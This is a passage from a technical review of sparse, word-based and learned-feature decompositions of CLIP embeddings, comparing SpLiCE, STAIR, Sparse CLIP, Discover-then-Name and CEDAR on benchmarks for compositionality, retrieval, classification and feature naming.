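A decomposition can't recover information the embedding lacks, so it matters whether CLIP's embeddings encode who is eating whom. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this with 23,937 images and pairs of captions like the one above. Random guessing would score 50%. CLIP averaged 61% on verbs and 56% on spatial relations such as "behind". On a similar test with properties ("the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door"), it scored 62%.

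They also found that most models lost little accuracy in ordinary retrieval when the words in every caption were shuffled. A model can therefore do well at retrieval, and at the matching task used to train CLIP, without learning how word order affects meaning.

Later tests gave similar results. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) describes Winoground, a test in which each item has two images and two captions with the same words in a different order. CLIP-like models score only slightly above chance on it.

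However, the image vector may still contain the information even when matching is poor. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* tested this with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's vectors to name the colour of one particular object, such as the cube in a scene with a cube and a sphere. The classifiers scored 96% on image vectors and 100% on text vectors, against about 12% for guessing among the eight colours. But when CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it scored only 58%, against 50% for guessing.

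The classifiers can partly succeed without knowing which colour belongs to which object. The researchers also trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects, and the same kind of classifier still reached 66% on images and 85% on text. The result for images is therefore more convincing than the result for text. A second experiment supports the image result. It tested whether a single red sphere could be detected among green spheres and red cubes, which contain the same colours and shapes with or without the red sphere. A classifier trained on image vectors was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while matching images with captions stayed at chance.

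For colours and objects, then, the information is in the image vector and gets lost when image vectors meet text vectors. SpLiCE depends on exactly that step, since it builds image vectors out of text vectors. Two-word phrases look like an obvious remedy, because "red cube" and "blue sphere" state the pairing outright. But tests of CLIP's linearity suggest that the vector for a phrase is roughly the sum of the vectors for its words. If so,

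"red cube" + "blue sphere" ≈ "red" + "cube" + "blue" + "sphere" ≈ "blue cube" + "red sphere".

The right description and the wrong one would rebuild nearly the same vector, so SpLiCE would have little basis for choosing between them. How serious this is depends on how much the vectors of real phrases differ from the sum of their word vectors.

Whether CLIP's vectors contain as much about relations is less clear. The researchers who trained the colour classifiers learned their matrix for text vectors using captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives as wrong answers. The matrix raised accuracy on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' relation test from 63% to 82%. Some of this gain may not depend on the images, since a model can learn to reject "the grass is eating the horse" as an odd sentence. The SugarCrepe benchmark is a better test because its wrong captions are fluent and sensible. Accuracy on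 its swapped-word captions rose from 62% to 74% when the matrix was trained on COCO, and to 68% when it was trained on web captions. The matrix did not improve spatial reasoning until its training data included spatial examples.

Retraining CLIP itself also helps. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports improvements of 14.4% on relations and 21.9% on word order. But even with a better embedding, a flat list of words would not show how the words relate to each other.

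He and colleagues added relational phrases to their vocabulary, each combining a relation such as "has a" or "made of" with an adjective and a noun. With all the training images, these phrases raised accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% on dishes and from 91.5% to 92.6% on aerial photographs. But "has a" followed by a description names only one of the two things in the relation, so these phrases are closer to detailed properties than to statements like "the horse is eating the grass".

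### Events, themes and moods

Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE was biased towards nouns on every dataset they examined, and they conclude that both CLIP and the decompositions are highly object-centred. The vocabulary may contribute to this bias, since web captions probably contain more nouns than verbs. A list of nouns can still describe events, because "wedding", "race" and "feast" are nouns.

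STAIR's lists include many such words. Besides "wedding", STAIR gives the cake-cutting photograph "receptions" with a weight of 1.09 and "slicing" with 0.98. It gives a photograph of people in kayaks "competitors", "regatta" and "race", although the caption mentions only a couple of people on the ocean. For two waterfowl that the caption describes as floating together, it gives "mating" a weight of 1.18 and "sired" 0.95. These words may well come from texts that often accompany such pictures rather than from what these ones show, in which case STAIR can suggest an event that did not take place.

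Moods are much rarer. Of the 180 entries that Chen and colleagues print, twenty for each of nine photographs, "stillness" is about the only one that clearly names a mood. A combination of other words could suggest a mood indirectly, as "grey", "empty" and "harbour" might suggest loneliness, but the reader would have to supply it.

The best measurements concern actions in video. Peirone and colleagues compared SpLiCE and GRACE with the dense vectors of Perception-Encoder. The EgoMCQ task is to choose which of five clips fits a description. When all five come from the same video, they probably share a setting and many objects, so the action matters more. The Charades-Ego task is to identify which of 157 everyday actions a video shows, scored by mean average precision, which would be 100 if the right videos always ranked first.

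| Test | Dense | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoMCQ, clips from different videos | 84.88 | 79.04 | 81.35 |
| EgoMCQ, clips from the same video | 37.64 | 34.60 | 35.43 |
| Charades-Ego | 31.30 | 26.94 | 25.99 |

Random guessing would score 20% on EgoMCQ. SpLiCE keeps 91% of the dense model's advantage over guessing when the clips come from different videos and 83% when they come from the same video. GRACE keeps 95% and 87%. Both methods therefore lose somewhat more on the same-video task, which depends on recognizing the action, but the dense model is not good at that task either.

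The results for human ratings of video similarity are more favourable. In the comparison with the other video's caption, the correlation for the main action was 51.1 with the dense vectors and 50.6 with SpLiCE's rebuilt ones. For the main subjects, it fell from 57.9 to 41.0. If words represented things well and actions badly, we would expect the larger drop for actions.

The vocabulary probably explains it. Peirone and colleagues took the verbs and nouns from captions of first-person videos, which have many words for what hands do and presumably few for what people look like. The information a decomposition preserves seems to depend heavily on which captions its words came from.

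Peirone and colleagues also tried to predict a video's general setting, such as cooking or sports, from its concept weights alone. A classifier reached a mean average precision of 86.1 with SpLiCE's weights, using 633 concepts, and 72.5 with GRACE's, using about 29. Combinations of words can therefore identify broad themes, though the more accurate classifier used far too many concepts for a person to read. Cooking is also easy to infer from objects such as pans and onions. None of these benchmarks tests for emotions, atmosphere or symbols, where the same objects can have very different meanings.

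### Regularities without a word

Researchers can simulate a concept that has no word by removing the words for a familiar one. He et al. did this with Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. They took the 10,000 most common English words, removed those that can describe food, and trained their classifier on the rest. They also tried the food words alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

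| Labelled photographs per dish | All words | Without food words | Only food words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6 | 29.7 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 74.5 | 81.2 |
| 16 | 88.9 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| All (about 500) | 92.8 | 86.3 | 92.4 |

When all the training photographs are used, combinations of words unrelated to food identify the right dish 86% of the time. The error rate nearly doubles, from 7.2% to 13.7%, but the combinations retain most of the information. This is good evidence that a vocabulary can carry information about things it has no words for.

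This result is much weaker evidence that a person could read that information. The classifier learns its weights from labelled photographs and can use thousands of concepts as little more than directions in CLIP's space. With only one photograph per dish, it depends more on words that already fit the picture, and its accuracy falls by half. A reader who sees a short list of words for an unfamiliar regularity is probably closer to this case, because they haven't seen 500 labelled examples.

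The imitation is also imperfect. There are many words for food, so the captions CLIP learned from describe it often and in detail. A regularity that no language names would rarely appear in captions, so CLIP may represent it less clearly.

### Longer and better word lists

If combinations fall short, a larger vocabulary might make them unnecessary, but its benefits depend on the task. On CIFAR-100, SpLiCE was less accurate with 5,000 words than with 10,000, whether the words came from LAION or COCO captions. At 10,000 words, the two sources performed almost identically. He and colleagues found no such benefit on aerial photographs, where accuracy with all the training images stayed between 92.4% and 92.7% as they increased the vocabulary from 3,000 words to 30,000.

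These results are compatible. SpLiCE uses no labelled images, so when a word is missing, it can only use other words close in meaning. The classifier from He and colleagues can learn to compensate for a missing word, and its filter selects only a small share of the vocabulary anyway. It also has to distinguish only 45 types of aerial scene.

Peirone and colleagues tested vocabulary size and source together on video. They started with 2,139 common verbs and nouns and removed redundant ones by repeatedly selecting the word whose vector was least explained by those already selected. After "dog", for example, "puppy" would add little and "beach" would add more. They made lists of 343 and 79 words, the numbers of dimensions needed to cover 90% and 50% of the variation among the word vectors. They also tried an official list that groups related words and a list of plausible concepts written by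 the language model GPT-5.4.

| Vocabulary | Entries | Correlation with human ratings | EgoMCQ, different videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All common verbs and nouns | 2,139 | 56.3 | 82.08 |
| Reduced, 90% of variation | 343 | 51.4 | not given |
| Reduced, 50% of variation | 79 | 42.1 | not given |
| Official grouped list | 700 | 51.0 | 81.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 414 | 52.3 | 80.28 |

Peirone and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen concepts are enough to keep most of the quality. This is fair for the 343 words, which make up a sixth of the vocabulary and preserve 91% of the correlation, but too generous for the 79 words, which lose a quarter of the correlation.

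The GPT-5.4 list matched human ratings slightly better than the longer official list did, although it required little knowledge of the videos. Lists from language models have not always worked this well. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced SpLiCE's vocabulary with one that a language model had written for earlier concept-based classifiers, both accuracy and similarity to the original vectors fell significantly. As an example of what can go wrong, He and colleagues report that in one of those earlier classifiers, the top three concepts for a polar bear included "referees" and "a note from Santa".

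The official list's weakness seems to be that it groups different actions under one word. It merges "brush", "dust", "mop", "sanitize" and "scrub" into "clean", which makes little difference when the task is to pick one clip out of five unrelated ones. But people who judge how similar two videos are probably notice whether somebody is mopping a floor or brushing a coat.

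## What changes when the dimensions are freed from the vocabulary?

Even a much better word list leaves every dimension tied to a word. If this wastes capacity, as critics of fixed vocabularies argue, a model should improve when researchers remove the tie. The closest existing test is the single-stage version of STAIR that Chen and colleagues trained. It has the same architecture and the same 30,522 dimensions, but nothing keeps each dimension tied to its word.

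### STAIR with and without its words

The table's retrieval rows show R@1, and its classification row shows an average over nine datasets. The last two rows show how often the true ImageNet label ranked high enough among all 30,522 word pieces. All figures are percentages.

| Test | CLIP | STAIR, single stage | STAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, caption to image | 36.2 | 40.5 | 41.1 |
| COCO, image to caption | 53.4 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
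| Flickr30K, caption to image | 63.0 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| Flickr30K, image to caption | 79.6 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| Classification, average | 64.0 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| True label ranked first | 13.7 | 0.0 | 32.9 |
| True label in the top 100 | 51.9 | 0.6 | 87.7 |

Freeing the dimensions from the vocabulary hardly changes retrieval, but it makes the embedding unreadable. The single-stage model's labels are barely better than a random choice of 100 word pieces, which would include any given piece 0.3% of the time.

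Its dimensions still have meaning, though. The dimensions labeled "eminent" and "nottingham" always rank highest for teddy bears, so someone who looked at enough pictures could relabel both as "teddy bear".

When its dimensions are not tied to vocabulary words, STAIR keeps most of its lead over CLIP in finding COCO images and all of its lead in finding captions. Most of the retrieval gain therefore doesn't depend on readable dimensions or the extra training steps.

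Tying dimensions to words seems to help with classification. The single-stage model did worse than CLIP on six of the nine datasets, and its average score was 2.1 points below the readable model's. Most of that gap comes from SVHN, the house-number test, where the readable model scored 53.0% and the single-stage model 39.4%. Dimensions that stand for written symbols are probably useful when a picture contains writing. For a photograph whose caption mentions only a sign and a brick house, STAIR's strongest word pieces are "abbey", "westminster" and "nw", which evidently come from the text on the sign.

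The readable model's longer training may still hide a loss in performance from tying its dimensions to words. When Chen and colleagues doubled CLIP's batch size, CLIP gained about three points both in COCO caption-to-image search and on ImageNet. If longer training improved the single-stage model by as much, it would beat the readable one by about two points on both tests. This is only a guess, because a larger batch is not the same as longer training.

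The single-stage model was also not completely free of the vocabulary. Its output layer shares its word vectors with the text encoder, so each dimension starts out with some connection to a word. None of the benchmarks targets relations, themes or moods, so the model could have learned dimensions for these without scoring higher on tests of plain scenes and objects.

### Learned dictionaries in SpLiCE

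Bhalla and colleagues made a similar comparison on an already trained CLIP model, so the length of CLIP's training could not affect the result. They replaced SpLiCE's 15,000 words and phrases with 15,000 learned directions. Their algorithm solves the same problem as SpLiCE but adjusts the dictionary as well as the weights on its entries to reconstruct COCO embeddings as closely as possible. They learned one dictionary from images and another from captions.

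They then used the rebuilt vectors for retrieval on samples of 1,024 items from COCO. With short descriptions, the word dictionary did better than every other dictionary. The dictionary learned from images did slightly better than the words only when finding images by caption with more than 30 active entries. That is close to SpLiCE's own limit of 32 words, about the length where a description stops being readable.

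This is a good result for the words, especially since the learned directions had the advantage of being fitted to COCO. However, they were fitted to reduce reconstruction error, and a direction can do that by capturing something captions never mention, which doesn't help match images with captions. SpLiCE's dictionary consists of text vectors, which suit that task better. We can therefore conclude little from this experiment about dimensions learned through matching, as Sparse CLIP's are.

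### Sparse CLIP against a dense model

Qin and colleagues compared both versions of Sparse CLIP, labelled below by their average number of active dimensions, with a dense model of the same type. In the bounding-box test, the model must name a single object inside a marked rectangle. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs chosen because earlier classifiers got them wrong. All figures are percentages, and the retrieval rows show R@1.

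| Test | Dense | Sparse, 469 active | Sparse, 344 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 75.9 | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 67.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Six general datasets, average | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Six specialised datasets, average | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Objects in bounding boxes | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| COCO, caption to image | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
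| COCO, image to caption | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The half-point gain on the general datasets depends on ImageNet-A. Without it, the average is 76.6% for the dense model and 76.4% for the first sparse model. Sparse CLIP therefore seems to match the dense model at classification, which is still impressive with fewer than 1% of a vector's entries active.

Retrieval is clearly worse. Qin and colleagues suspect that few active dimensions and a low cap on CLIP's scaling factor make the model concentrate on a picture's main subject, whereas COCO captions usually mention several objects. The bounding-box results fit this explanation, because each box is drawn around one object and the sparser model does best there despite being the worst at retrieval. But the low cap could also harm retrieval in some other way. Training a dense model with the same cap would help separate the cap's effect from that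 of sparsity.

If the explanation is right, Sparse CLIP may be poorly suited to relations, which involve at least two things. Freeing the dimensions from words does not by itself make an embedding better at representing complex scenes.

Qin and colleagues also tested the models on questions that go beyond naming objects. They connected each image encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and trained the combination to answer questions about images. On AI2D, which covers diagrams, the sparser encoder scored 70.6, compared with 67.2 for the dense one and 66.4 for the other sparse one. On TextVQA, which covers writing in pictures, the less sparse encoder did best, with 51.3 against 48.9 for the dense one. Neither sparse model was consistently better, so these results suggest that little was lost rather than that the learned dimensions captured more. The scores also depend heavily on the language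 model.

In COCO caption-to-image search, STAIR scored 4.9 points higher than its dense counterpart, while the better Sparse CLIP model scored 1.8 points lower than its own. This doesn't show that word dimensions are better than learned ones, because Sparse CLIP also uses a larger image encoder, different training data and another way of making vectors sparse. Its dense counterpart scored 45.5%, compared with 36.2% for STAIR's, so there was probably less room to improve.

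The way STAIR combines image patches may matter more than its vocabulary. Taking the highest score over all patches could preserve the secondary subjects that Sparse CLIP seems to miss. The single-stage STAIR combines patches the same way and achieves nearly the same retrieval gain, even though its dimensions are unreadable.

### Naming a learned feature

Learned dimensions work for classification and search without names, but people need names to interpret them. To name them, Qin and colleagues use a list of 98,619 words, which contains the first word of every synonym set in WordNet, a large lexical database, and the 20,000 most common English words. They report that the words and images that most strongly activate a dimension usually agree, but they give no figure.

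The top word for a dimension, the one it responds to most strongly, is not always a good name for it. The "British" dimension responds most strongly to city names, so a program that took the top word would probably have named it after a city. The "dog rose" dimension still responds to rose hips at the end of training, which is not clear from its name.

In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao, Mahajan and colleagues automated the naming. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features and named each learned feature after the word, among the 20,000 most common in English, whose text vector had the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction.

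Suppose a feature responds to decorated Christmas trees, and its direction has a similarity of 0.30 with "tree" and 0.26 with "ornaments" (invented numbers), so it is named "tree". Adding "christmas tree" to the list, with a similarity of 0.36, would change the feature's name but not the feature itself.

Rao and colleagues found real cases like this. Two features were called "tree", although one responded to Christmas trees and the other to trees in fields. Adding "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the list gave each a suitable name, while removing "tree" gave them the worse names "ornaments" and "branches". Two features called "bridge" became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" when the list was improved, but became "prague" and "lisbon" when "bridge" was missing. The cities do have prominent bridges of these kinds, but a reader who saw only "prague" would be badly misled.

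So the vocabulary limit returns when learned features need names. It is less serious than in STAIR, because correcting the list only requires comparing vectors again, not a new model. The features also separated the two kinds of tree before anyone had named the difference. A fixed vocabulary with only "tree" would have one dimension for both and would need other words to distinguish them.

Rao and colleagues also asked people whether the images for a feature had something in common and whether its name fit. Features whose directions were close to their word's vector did well on both questions. When the best available word was a poor match, the images were often less consistent too. A low similarity can therefore mean that the list lacks the right word or that the feature has no clear meaning. Some features had consistent images but inaccurate names. These are the most promising place to look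 for concepts beyond the list, but a longer list might name many of them, as it did with the Christmas trees.

### What the names affect

Renaming a feature doesn't change its values, so the names have no effect on a classifier that uses the features. *Discover-then-Name* compares such a classifier with three earlier methods that took their concepts from lists made for each task. All four use the same CLIP image encoder, and the figures are accuracy in percent.

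| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on dense CLIP | 80.2 | 55.1 | 83.1 |
| Learned features, named afterwards | 79.5 | 55.1 | 82.1 |
| CDM, listed concepts | 79.3 | 52.6 | 80.5 |
| LaBo, listed concepts | 78.9 | not given | 81.2 |
| LF-CBM, listed concepts | 75.4 | 50.6 | 77.4 |

The learned features did best among the concept-based methods on all three datasets, even though they were learned from a separate image collection. Their advantage was clearest on Places365, which contains scenes such as junkyards and glaciers. For one junkyard photograph, the important features included "corrosion" and "abandoned". "Abandoned" comes close to a theme, but it is also an ordinary word that a vocabulary list could contain. The methods differ in more than the origin of their concepts, so the table does not show exactly how much of the advantage comes from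 learning them.

Feature names matter a lot when someone wants to edit a classifier. On a version of Waterbirds, Rao and colleagues trained a classifier that used only five features for each kind of bird, then kept only the bird-related ones. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land, and from 71.3% to 86.6% for landbirds on water. This works only if people can tell which features are about birds, because a background feature with a bird's name would be kept.

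Searching for a concept by name with CLIP can also work better than using a learned feature. When Rao and colleagues used the attributes in a labelled dataset as their list of names, the matched features had an overlap of 18.3 out of 100 with the human labels. Searching for the attribute names directly with CLIP gave 22.0.

### Features that respond only to images

Qin and colleagues name dimensions by running a list of words through the text encoder, so their method requires features that respond to both words and images. It suits Sparse CLIP, but Papadimitriou and colleagues found in 2025 that many features of ordinary sparse autoencoders respond to only one of the two. The method cannot name a feature that never responds to text.

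Comparing a feature's direction with the directions of words, as Rao and colleagues do, can still work when the feature responds only to images. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether each feature's direction alone could separate image vectors from text vectors. Many did hardly better than chance, although the features responded mainly to one type of input. These directions seem to carry meaning that images and texts share, so the nearest word may well describe them. The nearest word would be little help in interpreting a direction that mostly separates images from texts.

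Their "bridge score" suggests another source of names. For an image feature i and a text feature j, it is

B(i, j) = (average of z_i × z_j) × cos(d_i, d_j),

where z_i is the strength of the image feature, z_j is the strength of the text feature for the matching caption, and d_i and d_j are their directions. The score is high if the two features occur together and also point in similar directions.

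Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surfboard feature in images has an average product of 3 with a text feature for surfing and 2 with one for beaches. If the similarities between their directions are 0.4 and 0.1, multiplying gives scores of 1.2 and 0.2, so the surfing feature is the better description. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that an image feature for surfboards connects to a group of related descriptions. A reader could look at the captions behind those text features instead of a single word. This would not require a word list, but the feature would still need to correspond to something people write in captions.

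### Checking learned features against human concepts

Naming each feature separately can also miss concepts that are spread over several features. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* offers a way to look for these. A concept cone is everything that can be built from a set of directions d_1, d_2, …, d_n without negative weights:

C = {α_1 d_1 + α_2 d_2 + … + α_n d_n, with every α_i ≥ 0}.

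The cone of the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) contains their sum, (1.6, 0.8). It does not contain (0, 1), which would need a negative amount of the first direction. On this view, a human concept list and a learned dictionary are two ways of choosing a cone. Both methods combine their directions in the same way, so the dispute over vocabularies is about which directions to choose.

Reconstruction alone cannot determine which dictionary to choose, because many different dictionaries rebuild the same vectors about equally well. The proposed solution uses human concepts as a partial check. If a few learned directions combine to give a known concept, this is some evidence that the dictionary captures meaningful structure. The calculation resembles SpLiCE's, except that it builds a human concept from learned directions rather than an image from words.

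The experiments used three image models other than CLIP. The table shows results for one of them, a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, with a trained autoencoder and an untrained one whose directions were random. "Coverage" is how much of the human concept directions the cone can rebuild. "Predictability" is how well a linear formula predicts the human concept scores from the features. "Agreement" is how well the strongest features for an image match its strongest human concepts. All three measures have a maximum of 1.

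| Measure | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Predictability | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Agreement | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Random directions easily score best on coverage, for much the same reason that a large enough dictionary of meaningless entries can rebuild any CLIP vector. The other two measures are more useful. Together, the trained features contain most of the information in the human concept scores, but individual features rarely match individual concepts. So even a list with a perfect word for every human concept would lack good names for many of these features.

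On a bird dataset, predictability was 0.81 for the trained autoencoder and 0.71 for the random one, so a high score does not always reflect training. According to the paper, human concepts also depend on a limited and biased vocabulary.

It presents the check as leaving room for additional concepts, which is true of coverage and predictability but not of agreement. Agreement assigns every learned feature to the human concept it most resembles, so a strong feature that captured a regularity with no name would usually count as an error. A researcher who chose dictionaries by agreement would tend to reject the features that critics of word lists hope to find.

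### Rotation and captions instead of a list

Kubaty and colleagues take a more economical approach to learned dimensions. Since CLIP's training does not favour any particular rotation of its space, their 2026 method, CEDAR, looks for one in which the individual entries are more meaningful:

1. It subtracts the average embedding b from the embedding z and applies a rotation U.
2. It keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.
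3. It reverses the rotation, adds b back, and compares the result with z.

Training adjusts U to reduce the error, so that a few entries capture as much of the embedding as possible. Without step 2, the original vector can be recovered exactly, and the vector never gets longer.

For CLIP, the names again come from the nearest entry in a predefined vocabulary. Dimension 347 is called "lure", although the images that activate it most show caught fish and people with fishing equipment. "Fishing" would describe them better, and it is a common word, so the problem is probably the matching procedure rather than the length of the vocabulary.

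CEDAR's entries can also be negative, because the method keeps the entries with the largest absolute values. This brings back the difficulty that SpLiCE avoids by prohibiting negative weights.

Kubaty and colleagues also describe images without any word list. They apply the method to BLIP, a model that can write captions, and pass the reconstructed vectors to its text decoder. With only ten active entries per image token, the decoder described one picture as "a dog standing on the grass". The caption includes the relation between the dog and the grass, which readers would have to infer from the separate words "dog", "standing" and "grass".

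However, the caption describes the active entries together and does not show what any one of them means. The decoder may also add plausible words that do not come from the sparse vector, because it has learned how captions usually continue. Kubaty and colleagues suggest generating several captions and looking for recurring words to find what the vector consistently conveys. Captioning removes the limit of a fixed vocabulary, but a pattern that captions never express would still be hard to find.

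### When no word fits

A nearest-word procedure names every feature, even when no word fits. This can be worse than leaving such features unnamed, because a poor match like "prague" looks as informative as a good one like "bridge". Rao and colleagues discarded weak matches when they compared their features with labelled attributes. The same rule could mark weakly matched features as unnamed in an explanation, and the reader could then look at example images. A model that has only word dimensions has no separate feature to show when no word fits.

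Users can also avoid the naming list by starting from a phrase. Qin and colleagues run a word such as "dog" or "password" through Sparse CLIP's text encoder, find the dimensions the word activates most, and weaken or strengthen them before the image features reach a language model. In their examples, this changed a dog to a cat in the model's answer and suppressed a password. The procedure should also accept longer phrases, since the text encoder was trained on captions.

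In a test on 50,000 ImageNet images, suppressing an object's strongest dimensions moved the answers away from its name, and boosting another object's strongest dimensions moved them towards that object's name. But strong boosts to many dimensions often produced abnormally long answers, so Qin and colleagues recommend changing only one or two. The user also still has to describe what should change, so for a visual regularity without a name, they would have to start from a set of example images.
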